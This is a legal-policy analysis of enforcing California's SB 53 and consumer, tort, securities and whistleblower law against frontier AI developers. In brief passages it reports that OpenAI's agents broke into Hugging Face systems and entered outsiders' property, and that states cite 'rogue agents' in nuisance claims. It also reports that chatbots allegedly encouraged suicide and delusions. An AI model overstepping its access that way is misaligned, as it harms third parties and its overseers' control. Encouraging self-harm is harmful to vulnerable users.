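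Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, before the break-in became public, over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable even though the chatbot had encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide and helped mass shooters. The state sued under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, among other laws, and expressly disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. It also sued chief executive Sam Altman personally, which SB 53 would not allow. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, counts ten claims and reports that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages, an injunction and the surrender of profits.

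The table compares the three statutes. It uses the $41 million the developer in the earlier example gained by releasing a model ten days early, and assumes the developer is certain to pay.

| | SB 53 | California's Unfair Competition Law | Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Violations needed to cancel a $41 million gain | 41 | 16,400 | 4,100 |
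| Injunction | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance of good faith | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | No general exemption | Penalty only if the company knew or should have known |
| Individuals liable | No | Yes, if they took part | Yes, if they took part |

The general laws require many more violations, but a company with millions of customers can commit that many. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each user who saw a misleading safety claim, 4,100 violations would involve only a tiny fraction of those users. A million violations would carry a maximum penalty of $10 billion, which a court would reduce as excessive.

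States have recently won large sums from technology companies in this way. Consumer-protection suits brought $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Meta has also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, as Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes. That is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, whereas the likely maximum for a skipped test under SB 53 is about an hour of OpenAI's or less. *(The comparison is imperfect, because the Meta cases involved alleged harm to a great many children over several years.)*

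SB 53 also makes the older consumer laws more useful. For decades, the US Federal Trade Commission has treated companies that break their own privacy policies as deceiving their customers. A frontier AI framework is a similar public promise, and any state, even one with no AI law, can argue that breaking it is deceptive under that state's consumer law.

These laws have weaknesses too. A company can defend a statement such as "safety is core to our mission" as sales talk that no reasonable person would take literally. If a company skips a test on a model it uses only internally, it may not have deceived any customer, and the state then has to argue that the practice was unfair, which is a vaguer standard, or that it created a public nuisance.

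Nuisance claims are unpredictable. California cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint in 2000 and won an order for more than $1 billion to remove it from old houses. An appeal court reduced the amount, and the case settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta's theory fits the traditional idea of nuisance somewhat better, because the victims are outsiders whose property OpenAI's agents entered, but no court has ruled on whether nuisance law covers AI testing.

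For now, consumer-protection law is the stronger tool when a developer has misled its customers. It allows injunctions and can apply to executives, and its penalties grow with the number of people deceived. SB 53 is better suited to a broken promise that customers never noticed and that has not yet hurt anyone, because the state would not have to prove deception, unfairness or a nuisance. An Attorney General with good evidence of such a breach could bring claims under both laws.

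### The investigations by other states

Several states have been investigating OpenAI at once. A coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed the company on June 12, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Goddard (2026), *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*. They asked about advertising, health data, children and older people, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama opened its own investigation, and Montana opened another with several other states.

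On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits mainly concern ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and other users, but some of the states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). According to Vinyas, most of the states also call unsafe testing itself unfair or unconscionable, and Arkansas and Florida cite incidents involving rogue agents in their nuisance arguments. None of these suits has yet reached judgment.

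In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan sees them as a sign that attorneys general have become willing to act quickly against AI developers. Bonta did move fast, suing less than four months after OpenAI announced the break-in, but a victim had also confirmed it and outside researchers had written a report on it. An attorney general would take much longer to act on a breach that nobody had heard of.

### One public enforcer

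California's Unfair Competition Law lets district attorneys, some city attorneys and people who have lost money sue, but only the Attorney General can seek the penalty under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws also let only the state's attorney general seek their penalties.

One reason to leave enforcement to attorneys general is consistency. Frameworks contain many technical terms that nobody has interpreted, and a developer that faced dozens of enforcers might have to satisfy dozens of readings of the same sentence. A public official also has less reason than a private lawyer to bring a weak case in the hope of a settlement. And investigators will see information that thieves and rival companies would want, including security plans for model weights. A California official who improperly discloses material obtained through an investigative subpoena commits a misdemeanor, and limiting the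 number of offices that hold such material reduces the risk of a leak.

The main argument against a single enforcer is that one person can decide not to act. If Bonta did nothing about the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, the Midas Project would have no way to appeal. Attorneys general are usually elected, often want higher office and may not want to fight a large local employer. They may also sue a company because it is unpopular. The suits against OpenAI ease the worry about politics a little, because officials from both political parties have brought them. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general, while Bonta is a Democrat. But every attorney general has the same incentive to pursue a famous case like OpenAI's over a company that has kept its problems quiet.

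Expertise and staffing may be a tighter limit. In February 2026 Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The state legislature was then considering a bill to require such a program. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, describe plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Reuters did not report the program's budget or staff numbers. The front page of the complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, which gives some idea of the scale of the legal work. The office also enforces California's other consumer laws.

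The program's early work dealt with more familiar harms. In January Bonta had sent Elon Musk's xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualized images that its chatbot Grok had made of real people. Anyone can recognize the problem with such an image, but to judge whether a developer's biological-weapons evaluation was adequate, the office would need people who could have designed one, and AI companies pay such people far more than a state can.

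California Attorney General Bonta has extra influence over OpenAI because he supervises charities and the company's parent is still a nonprofit foundation. He lacks this influence over most of its rivals, including Anthropic and Google, which have no such parent. His office helped oversee OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and afterward told the company that the state had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products.

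### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When the idea returned that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General.

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order assigned lawsuits against states to an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself; only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law already conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

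Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* sets out the likely arguments. According to the order, some state laws against bias force models to give false answers. That claim has little to do with SB 53, which does not regulate model outputs.

The free-speech argument, that a duty to publish a safety framework is compelled speech, is more serious. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and other controversial content. The information SB 53 requires is more factual, such as which tests a company ran, but it also includes the company's opinion of how dangerous its models are. Companies can raise such arguments without the federal government's help. In December 2025 xAI sued California's attorney general,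 Rob Bonta, to block a different law, which requires developers to disclose their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

The argument from interstate commerce looks weaker. Critics say that California in effect regulates the whole country, because a developer can hardly write a separate framework for each state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs, even though most of the farmers affected were in other states.

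The order did not stop New York and Illinois from going ahead with their frontier AI laws, or other states from suing OpenAI. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The major companies have signed a safety agreement with the White House, but it is not binding.

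If Congress overrides state AI laws, the powers attorneys general keep will depend on the wording. A ban on state laws written specifically for AI would eliminate SB 53's penalty but could leave the Unfair Competition Law and Florida's act in place, because those apply to every business. Attorneys general could then still sue over a false safety claim, but no state law would require a developer to publish a framework that they could check.

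### Developers outside the United States

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that anyone can already download countless AI models and that "many of these models have been developed overseas". The act makes no exception for foreign companies. A laboratory owned by a large Chinese group such as Alibaba could easily pass the revenue threshold because affiliates' revenue counts, but an independent laboratory might not.

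A California court first needs jurisdiction over the company. Even when it sued OpenAI, Florida devoted several paragraphs of its complaint to jurisdiction, citing the company's many users and revenue in the state. A Chinese developer that sells model access to Californian businesses has similar ties to California. A developer that only posts its weights online for anyone to download has a stronger argument against jurisdiction. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts had no power over an English manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there, because the company had not directed its business at New Jersey.

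Evidence would be hard to get because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. A subpoena for test logs would probably produce nothing. The company might not appear in court, and the court could then rule against it by default.

The state would then have to collect the penalty. Courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties, and California's law on foreign judgments excludes fines. The Attorney General could take only what the company had in the United States, such as a bank account or money American customers owed it. In March 2025, Missouri won a default judgment of about $24 billion against China and several Chinese institutions over the hoarding of medical supplies during the pandemic, and then had to look for Chinese-owned property it could seize.

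Enforcement is therefore difficult more because the developer is abroad than because the weights are open. Meta has also published the weights of many models, but its headquarters are in California, where the state can question its staff and collect penalties. The threat of a penalty works on a foreign developer only if the company wants to keep doing business in the United States. The state can much more easily reach an American company that sells a service built on a foreign model. But that company may not count as the model's developer under SB 53, so the Attorney General might again have to rely on consumer-protection law and on whatever the company had told its customers about safety.

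## Private lawsuits

A customer who suspects a frontier developer of lying about its safety tests cannot sue for the penalty in SB 53. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, the penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". New York and Illinois also let only their attorneys general sue for penalties. Both states' laws add that they create no private right of action, meaning a right for people or firms to sue over a violation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that California's act has no such disclaimer.

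The missing disclaimer probably doesn't help anyone who wants to sue under SB 53 itself. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that a statute creates a private right of action only if the legislature clearly intended one, and in SB 53 the legislature showed that intention only for employees who suffer retaliation. The omission matters more for suits under older laws, because all three acts leave existing rights and remedies in place.

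### What a private right of action would need

Two weeks after he signed SB 53, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that does let people sue if a violation injures them. The court can order the company to stop the violation, and can award the greater of the plaintiff's actual losses or $1,000 per violation. A winning plaintiff also recovers reasonable legal fees.

Without the fees and the $1,000, few people would sue under the law. American litigants normally pay their own lawyers, win or lose. Lawyers who represent individuals often work for a share of the winnings, commonly about a third, so they turn down cases where the client has lost little.

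Most breaches of SB 53 would cause almost no expected harm to each person. Suppose the skipped biological-weapons test in the earlier example adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 Americans. At the value per life used earlier, the expected harm is about $130 million, or 38 cents for each of the country's 340 million people. A class action, in which one plaintiff sues for many people at once, can combine small losses into a case large enough for a lawyer to take, but courts seldom award damages for a risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

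### When nobody has been hurt

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so plaintiffs in those courts need standing, which usually means a concrete injury of their own. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had put alerts on the files of people whose names matched those on a Treasury Department list of suspected terrorists and other criminals. As Troutman Pepper's *Supreme Court Decision* (2021) explains, most class members could not prove that the company had shown the alert to anyone else. It had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 people but had not shared the other 6,332 files.

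The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only people concretely harmed by the violation could claim damages in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The 6,332 class members could not, because the risk they had faced never materialized.

A false report about a biological-weapons test is an even weaker basis for a claim, because it concerns a model, while TransUnion's alerts concerned particular people. The court allowed for suits seeking an order to prevent a future injury, but only if the danger is imminent and substantial. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack at some unknown date probably doesn't meet that standard.

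A missing report might be easier to sue over. The law firm Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) notes that *TransUnion* limited suits over "informational injuries", meaning failures to receive information. But the Court distinguished these from suits under laws that entitle the whole public to information, such as *FEC v. Akins* (1998), in which it had let voters sue over a political group's undisclosed finances. SB 53 entitles everyone to see a transparency report, so if the legislature let people sue for a missing one, a federal court might hear the case.

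State courts do not have to follow Article III. In *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc*, decided in June 2026, a man who had applied to a trucking company sued over background-check forms that allegedly broke the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law at issue in *TransUnion*. The California Court of Appeal revived his class action although he had shown no harm. It held that standing depends on the statute's wording and purpose, and that a violation is enough if the statute offers fixed damages without proof of loss. An earlier 2026 decision, described in Proskauer's *Parsonage v. Wal-Mart Assocs., Inc* (2026), had let someone who got the job sue for $10,000 per violation over background-check paperwork. Other California judges disagree, and Fliegel and Simons (2026), two employment lawyers, write that *Askins* deepened a split among the state's appeal courts.

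Illinois's highest court read the same federal law the other way in *Fausett v. Walgreen* (2025), a case about card details on store receipts. The court required a concrete injury because the law does not explicitly authorize consumers to sue over violations, according to *Illinois Supreme Court Imposes Stricter Standing Test For “No-Injury” Class Actions* (Maatman, Zmick and Ryan, 2025). But Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that a violation alone can still be enough to sue in Illinois if a statute specifically authorizes the suit.

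Legislators in either state could therefore probably let people sue over a harmless breach of a frontier AI law if they said so plainly and set fixed damages. Since the 1970s, economists have studied whether legislators should allow such suits.

### The economics of private enforcement

Shavell's 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares lawsuits after an accident with regulation before it. He weighed four things:

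- **Knowledge.** If a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, liability works well, because the company chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail. Frontier developers do know more about their models than any state agency.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability works badly if the harm could exceed the company's assets, as an AI catastrophe could.
- **Chance of escaping suit.** Liability also works badly if victims cannot tell who harmed them. The survivors of a biological attack might never learn which model had helped the attacker.
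- **Administrative cost.** Courts are needed only after an accident, while a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time. This favors liability, especially when accidents are rare.

Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together. For frontier AI, the harder question is whether private parties, as well as the state, should be able to seek penalties before anyone is hurt.

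William Landes and Richard Posner argued in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975) that private enforcers would sue too much. A government can raise the fine and save money by catching fewer offenders, as Becker suggested. Private enforcers who keep the fine would catch more offenders as it rises, because a bigger fine makes each case more profitable and attracts more enforcers. Suppose the state fines a late filing $1 million and catches one in five, for an expected penalty of $200,000. If private lawyers could collect the million, they might catch four in five, and the expected penalty would be $800,000. The legislature could cut the fine to $250,000 to try to bring the expected penalty back to $200,000, but lawyers would then put less effort into finding well-hidden breaches.

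Landes and Posner also saw a benefit in public officials' freedom to ignore violations. Most rules cover some harmless conduct, which a sensible prosecutor ignores, but a private enforcer has no reason to ignore it if the case pays. For example, a company could break SB 53's duty to publish contact details without causing harm.

Polinsky replied in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1980) that private enforcers can also do too little. They don't bring cases that would cost them more than they would earn, even when the deterrence would be worth the expense to the public. Under SB 53, a lawyer with a share of a $2 million penalty would probably not spend $3 million on experts to prove that a biological-weapons evaluation was inadequate. So private enforcers would tend to bring too many cases about paperwork and too few about safeguards.

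### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois has tested private enforcement on a large scale. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans or similar data. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, plus legal fees. A plaintiff who lost more can claim the actual loss instead.

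Few people used the law until 2015, when Facebook users sued over a feature that recognized faces in photographs. The number of cases grew quickly after *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), in which an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue over a violation of their rights even if it caused them no other harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Walgreens to Fight Class Certification in Reload Receipt Lawsuit*.

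Facebook settled for $650 million, and a judge approved the deal in February 2021. About 1.6 million people had filed claims, and each was due at least $345. The settlement was less than three days of Facebook's 2020 revenue, but it was 325 times the likely maximum penalty for a skipped test and a false report under SB 53.

In November 2021 Facebook shut down its face recognition system worldwide and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear rules, so the settlement may have been only one cause. The law's effect is easier to see where companies treated Illinois differently. Sony, for example, would not sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognizes its owners' faces. The law changed what companies did, but it may also have kept the dog from Illinois residents who would have consented to face recognition.

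Most of the later defendants were ordinary employers whose workers clocked in with a fingerprint. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a company breaks the law every time it scans a finger without consent, not just the first time. The hamburger chain estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. The majority said that judges could award less and suggested that the legislature review the issue.

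In August 2024 the legislature amended the law so that a company that repeatedly collects the same person's fingerprint in the same way owes that person at most one award for it. A matching limit covers repeated disclosure. The table shows how much the counting rule mattered for White Castle.

| | Total for 9,500 workers | Per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Each scan counts (company's estimate) | More than $17 billion | About $1.8 million |
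| One award for negligent collection | $9.5 million | $1,000 |
| One award for reckless or intentional collection | $47.5 million | $5,000 |
| Actual settlement | $9.4 million | About $990 |

White Castle therefore paid about what one award per worker would have cost. But companies settle partly because they fear the worst possible result, which for 18 months was an absurdly large award.

Under Texas's biometric law, only the attorney general can sue, for penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law took its present form in 2009, but no attorney general sued under it until February 2022, when Texas sued Meta, Facebook's parent, over the same kind of face recognition. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion. That was more than twice what the private plaintiffs in Illinois won, but Texas sued almost seven years after they did, when the feature was already gone.

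Private enforcement would probably be less effective against frontier developers because their customers would have more trouble discovering violations. A worker knows that her employer scans her finger and that she never signed a consent form, but a customer cannot tell from a transparency report whether the developer ran the tests it reports.

Fixed damages would also depend on how many people can claim them rather than on how dangerous the model is. If each of the 400 business customers who received the false safety summary could claim $1,000, the developer would owe $400,000, about 1 percent of what it gained by releasing early. If ten million people who used the model could claim $1,000 each, it would owe $10 billion, although the risk of a biological attack would be the same.

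Fixed damages have nevertheless produced one of the largest private recoveries from an AI developer. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers after downloading pirated copies of their books. Copyright law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, without proof of loss. For roughly 480,000 works, Anthropic could have owed from $360 million to $72 billion, and it settled for about $3,000 per work. The books had owners who could sue, as face scans do, but a promise to run a safety test has no such owner.

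### Negligence claims

Someone harmed by a model can sue the developer for negligence without relying on SB 53. The plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care and caused the injury. Reasonable care is hard to define for a technology this new, but juries can compare the developer's conduct with its published framework. American courts generally admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, but they do not treat every broken rule as negligence, because that would penalize companies for setting high standards.

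California plaintiffs may also be able to rely on a presumption of negligence. Under section 669 of the state's Evidence Code, it applies if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the legislature passed the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of injury. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, so skipping a promised test could count as a violation.

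A developer would answer that SB 53 is a disclosure law, and the California Legislature did write in its findings that it intended "to create more transparency". But in the same sentence, the Legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A plaintiff's lawyer would quote that phrase because "due care" is a term from negligence law.

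A developer that kept every promise in its framework can also cite that compliance in its defense as evidence of care, but a court could still find it negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry did not carry them either.

Causation is often the hardest part to prove. If a developer skipped a safety test and its model was later used in an attack, the victims would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have acted on it, and that the attacker could not have succeeded without the model. The New York State Senate preserved a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. In 2025, California passed AB 316, which stops developers from escaping liability by arguing that the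 AI acted autonomously, but they can still blame a malicious user or dispute causation in other ways.

People who lose only money may be unable to recover damages. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a gas leak lost customers when residents moved out. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover damages for negligence because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A shop that lost a week's sales because an AI agent disabled its bank would face the same problem.

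The best-known private suits of 2025 and 2026 concern harm to individuals:

- Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026.
- The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he misused ChatGPT.
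- In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. It alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged the son's delusions about her.
- In March 2026 the family of a girl wounded in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI. The company had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not alerted the police.

None of these cases depends on a frontier AI framework, and each harm was too small to count as catastrophic under SB 53. The Raine case comes closest to the theory, because the parents amended their complaint to argue that OpenAI had weakened its own published rules on how its models should respond to talk of suicide. In the Adams and Tumbler Ridge cases, the victims were third parties, as most victims of an AI catastrophe would be.

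### Unfair-competition claims

California's Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue over a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. Private plaintiffs cannot collect penalties under it, but they can ask for an injunction and for money back.

Developers would argue that SB 53's word "only" blocks such a suit. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), which let a private company sue over illegal cigarette sales to minors even though the underlying laws gave the company no right to sue. A year later, in *Cel-Tech*, the court said that another statute blocks a claim only if that statute actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct.

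SB 53's wording favors the plaintiff. The word "only" limits who may recover "a civil penalty", not who may seek injunctions or refunds. California's legislators also know how to stop plaintiffs from using a violation of one law as the basis for a private suit under another. The state's consumer privacy act of 2018 expressly bars such suits, but SB 53 has no similar provision.

A bigger obstacle is that, since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show an injury in fact and a loss of money or property (Suh and Smith 2022, *Standing Requirements in California Law*). Being worried about a model is not enough. A business that paid for a model because of a false safety summary may qualify, because in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) the California Supreme Court allowed a suit by people who had bought locks only because they were falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A."

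The refunds would be small. If the 400 business customers had each paid $50,000 and a court found that the model was worth 5 percent less without the test, they would get back $1 million in total. Many technology companies' contracts also require customers to resolve disputes individually in private arbitration, which usually rules out a class action.

New York's amended consumer-protection law lets private plaintiffs sue over deceptive acts, but only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive ones, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026). Under this law, a customer could sue over a false safety claim but not over dangerous testing that the developer had never described.

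### Shareholder suits

Investors have the most money at stake when a false safety statement comes to light. If the news cut Anthropic's $2.2 trillion value by 0.1 percent, shareholders would lose $2.2 billion. Under federal law, investors can sue for their losses if a company's false statement inflated the price they paid for shares. They have to show that the statement was false and mattered to investors, and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

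Alphabet faced such a suit over a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. The company found the flaw in early 2018 but did not disclose it, and told investors that the risks to its business had not materially changed. The share price fell after *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October. A federal appeals court revived the shareholders' case in 2021, and Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million.

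A frontier developer that hid a failed safety test could face a similar claim. Judges often dismiss suits over vague assurances, but SB 53 makes such a claim easier to bring because it requires transparency reports to summarize specific assessments and their results, which can be plainly true or false.

Investors who sue must also show a loss. Buyers in Anthropic's November share sale could sue under a rule that does not require proof of intent, but damages under that rule depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price. The shares have since risen well above that price. OpenAI is not listed, so its investors would probably have to sue individually. Most shareholder suits about AI so far have accused companies of exaggerating what their products could do. Apple investors, for instance, sued in June 2025 over delayed AI features for Siri.

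Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for ignoring a vital risk. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, investors argued that the board had no proper system to oversee aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. Delaware law also lets shareholders inspect some company records before they sue, which few other private plaintiffs can do. In 2025 the state narrowed that right mostly to formal documents such as board minutes. A shareholder might therefore learn whether directors discussed a safety test but would probably not see the test logs.

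Shareholder suits deter some lies, but the money goes to investors rather than to people a model might hurt. If the share price does not fall when the public learns that a company skipped a safeguard, shareholders have no loss to sue over.

### Whether legislators should let private parties sue

The strongest warning from business is about cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the Illinois court in its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Fausett v. Walgreen Co* that companies could face "ruinous litigation" from people who had suffered no injury. The White Castle case shows that this worry is reasonable, but it concerns the size of awards, which legislators can limit. The federal Truth in Lending Act, for example, caps fixed damages in a class action at $1 million or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Frontier developers are also much better able to pay than White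 Castle.

A better objection is that private suits would make frameworks vaguer. A developer that already has one attorney general reading its promises would word them even more carefully if every plaintiffs' lawyer in the state could sue over them. Legislators could partly avoid this by allowing private suits only over missing documents and false statements, and leaving compliance with the framework to the state. But private lawyers would then be pursuing the breaches that are easiest to find, which the attorney general needs the least help with.

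Advocates of private suits draw their arguments from privacy law. EFF, a digital rights group, considers *TransUnion* wrongly decided and wants state courts to hear the suits it keeps out of federal court. Public Justice, a legal advocacy organization, says fixed damages are important when companies break the law without causing demonstrable harm. Their reasoning works best when the law protects something that belongs to the plaintiff, such as a credit file or a fingerprint. SB 53 protects the public as a whole, and paying $1,000 to each person who read a report would be poorly suited to that purpose.

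Advocates can also point to Texas, where 13 years passed before an attorney general used the biometric law. This is good evidence that a single enforcer may neglect a law, which supports giving someone else the power to enforce it. It is weaker evidence for class actions, since a legislature could instead let city attorneys sue or let private parties sue on the state's behalf for a share of the penalty.

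Private plaintiffs also have trouble getting evidence. The Attorney General can subpoena a developer's records before filing a case, but a private plaintiff generally gets them only after filing. If the complaint is mostly suspicion, a judge may dismiss the case before then. In federal securities cases, Congress has barred nearly all discovery until the judge decides whether to dismiss the case. Alphabet's shareholders got around this because *The Wall Street Journal* had obtained an internal memo warning that disclosing the Google+ flaw could draw scrutiny from regulators.

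## Employees as a source of evidence

The Alphabet case was able to continue because of an internal memo, and evidence that a developer has broken a safety promise will usually have to come from inside the company too. No agency routinely inspects developers under SB 53, and outsiders cannot tell a false test report from a true one. The Attorney General can subpoena records, but his office would have to guess which tests to ask about. If a developer skipped a test, the engineer who was supposed to run it could tell investigators who canceled it and where to find the messages.

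### What SB 53 offers an employee

SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. It bars every frontier developer, large or small, from punishing a "covered employee" for certain reports or using a contract to prevent those reports. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, explains that it is unclear how many people the law's protections cover. Theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, so a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk.

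SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a developer if she has reasonable cause to believe that it has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The act does not expressly protect her if she goes to a journalist.

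Large frontier developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company. Whoever makes a report gets a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in a report. A director would then find it hard to deny having known about a skipped test. But if only five people knew the test had been skipped, the company could probably guess who reported it, and LawAI notes that nothing explicitly forbids the company from trying to find out. The Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline protects callers' identities somewhat better, because officials must keep them confidential during their initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

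Suppose the developer fires the engineer two weeks after she reports the skipped test. If she sues and shows that her report probably contributed to the firing, the developer has to prove that it would have fired her anyway. This shift in the burden of proof matters because employers seldom write down an illegal motive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that it fired her for misconduct and that her objections played no part. She denies the misconduct, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

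A court can make the developer pay the legal fees of an employee who wins her case. It can also issue a temporary order, such as one reinstating her, if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the rules. The judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage other employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The state's own fine for retaliation is much weaker. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which is about what the $30 billion developer in the earlier example earns in ten seconds.

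### Who lost protection in the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments in early September 2025 removed everyone except covered employees. Contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies, and LawAI adds that frontier developers frequently use them for safety evaluations. The person who knows that a biological-weapons test never ran may therefore have no protection under the act.

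Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that wider whistleblower protection would have let more people use it unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. These concerns are a good reason not to protect leaks to the press, but a weaker reason to leave out contractors, because SB 53 protects only reports to officials and people inside the company, and exempts employees' reports from public records requests.

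Defenders of the final text can also point to section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports a reasonably suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for employees outside the covered group. Since a developer violates SB 53 by breaking its own framework, section 1102.5 would protect an accountant who learned of the skipped test and reported it, and the same shift in the burden of proof would apply.

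| Who makes the report | Protection for reporting a breach of SB 53 | Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
| Other employee | Section 1102.5 | Neither statute |
| Contractor | Neither statute | Neither statute |

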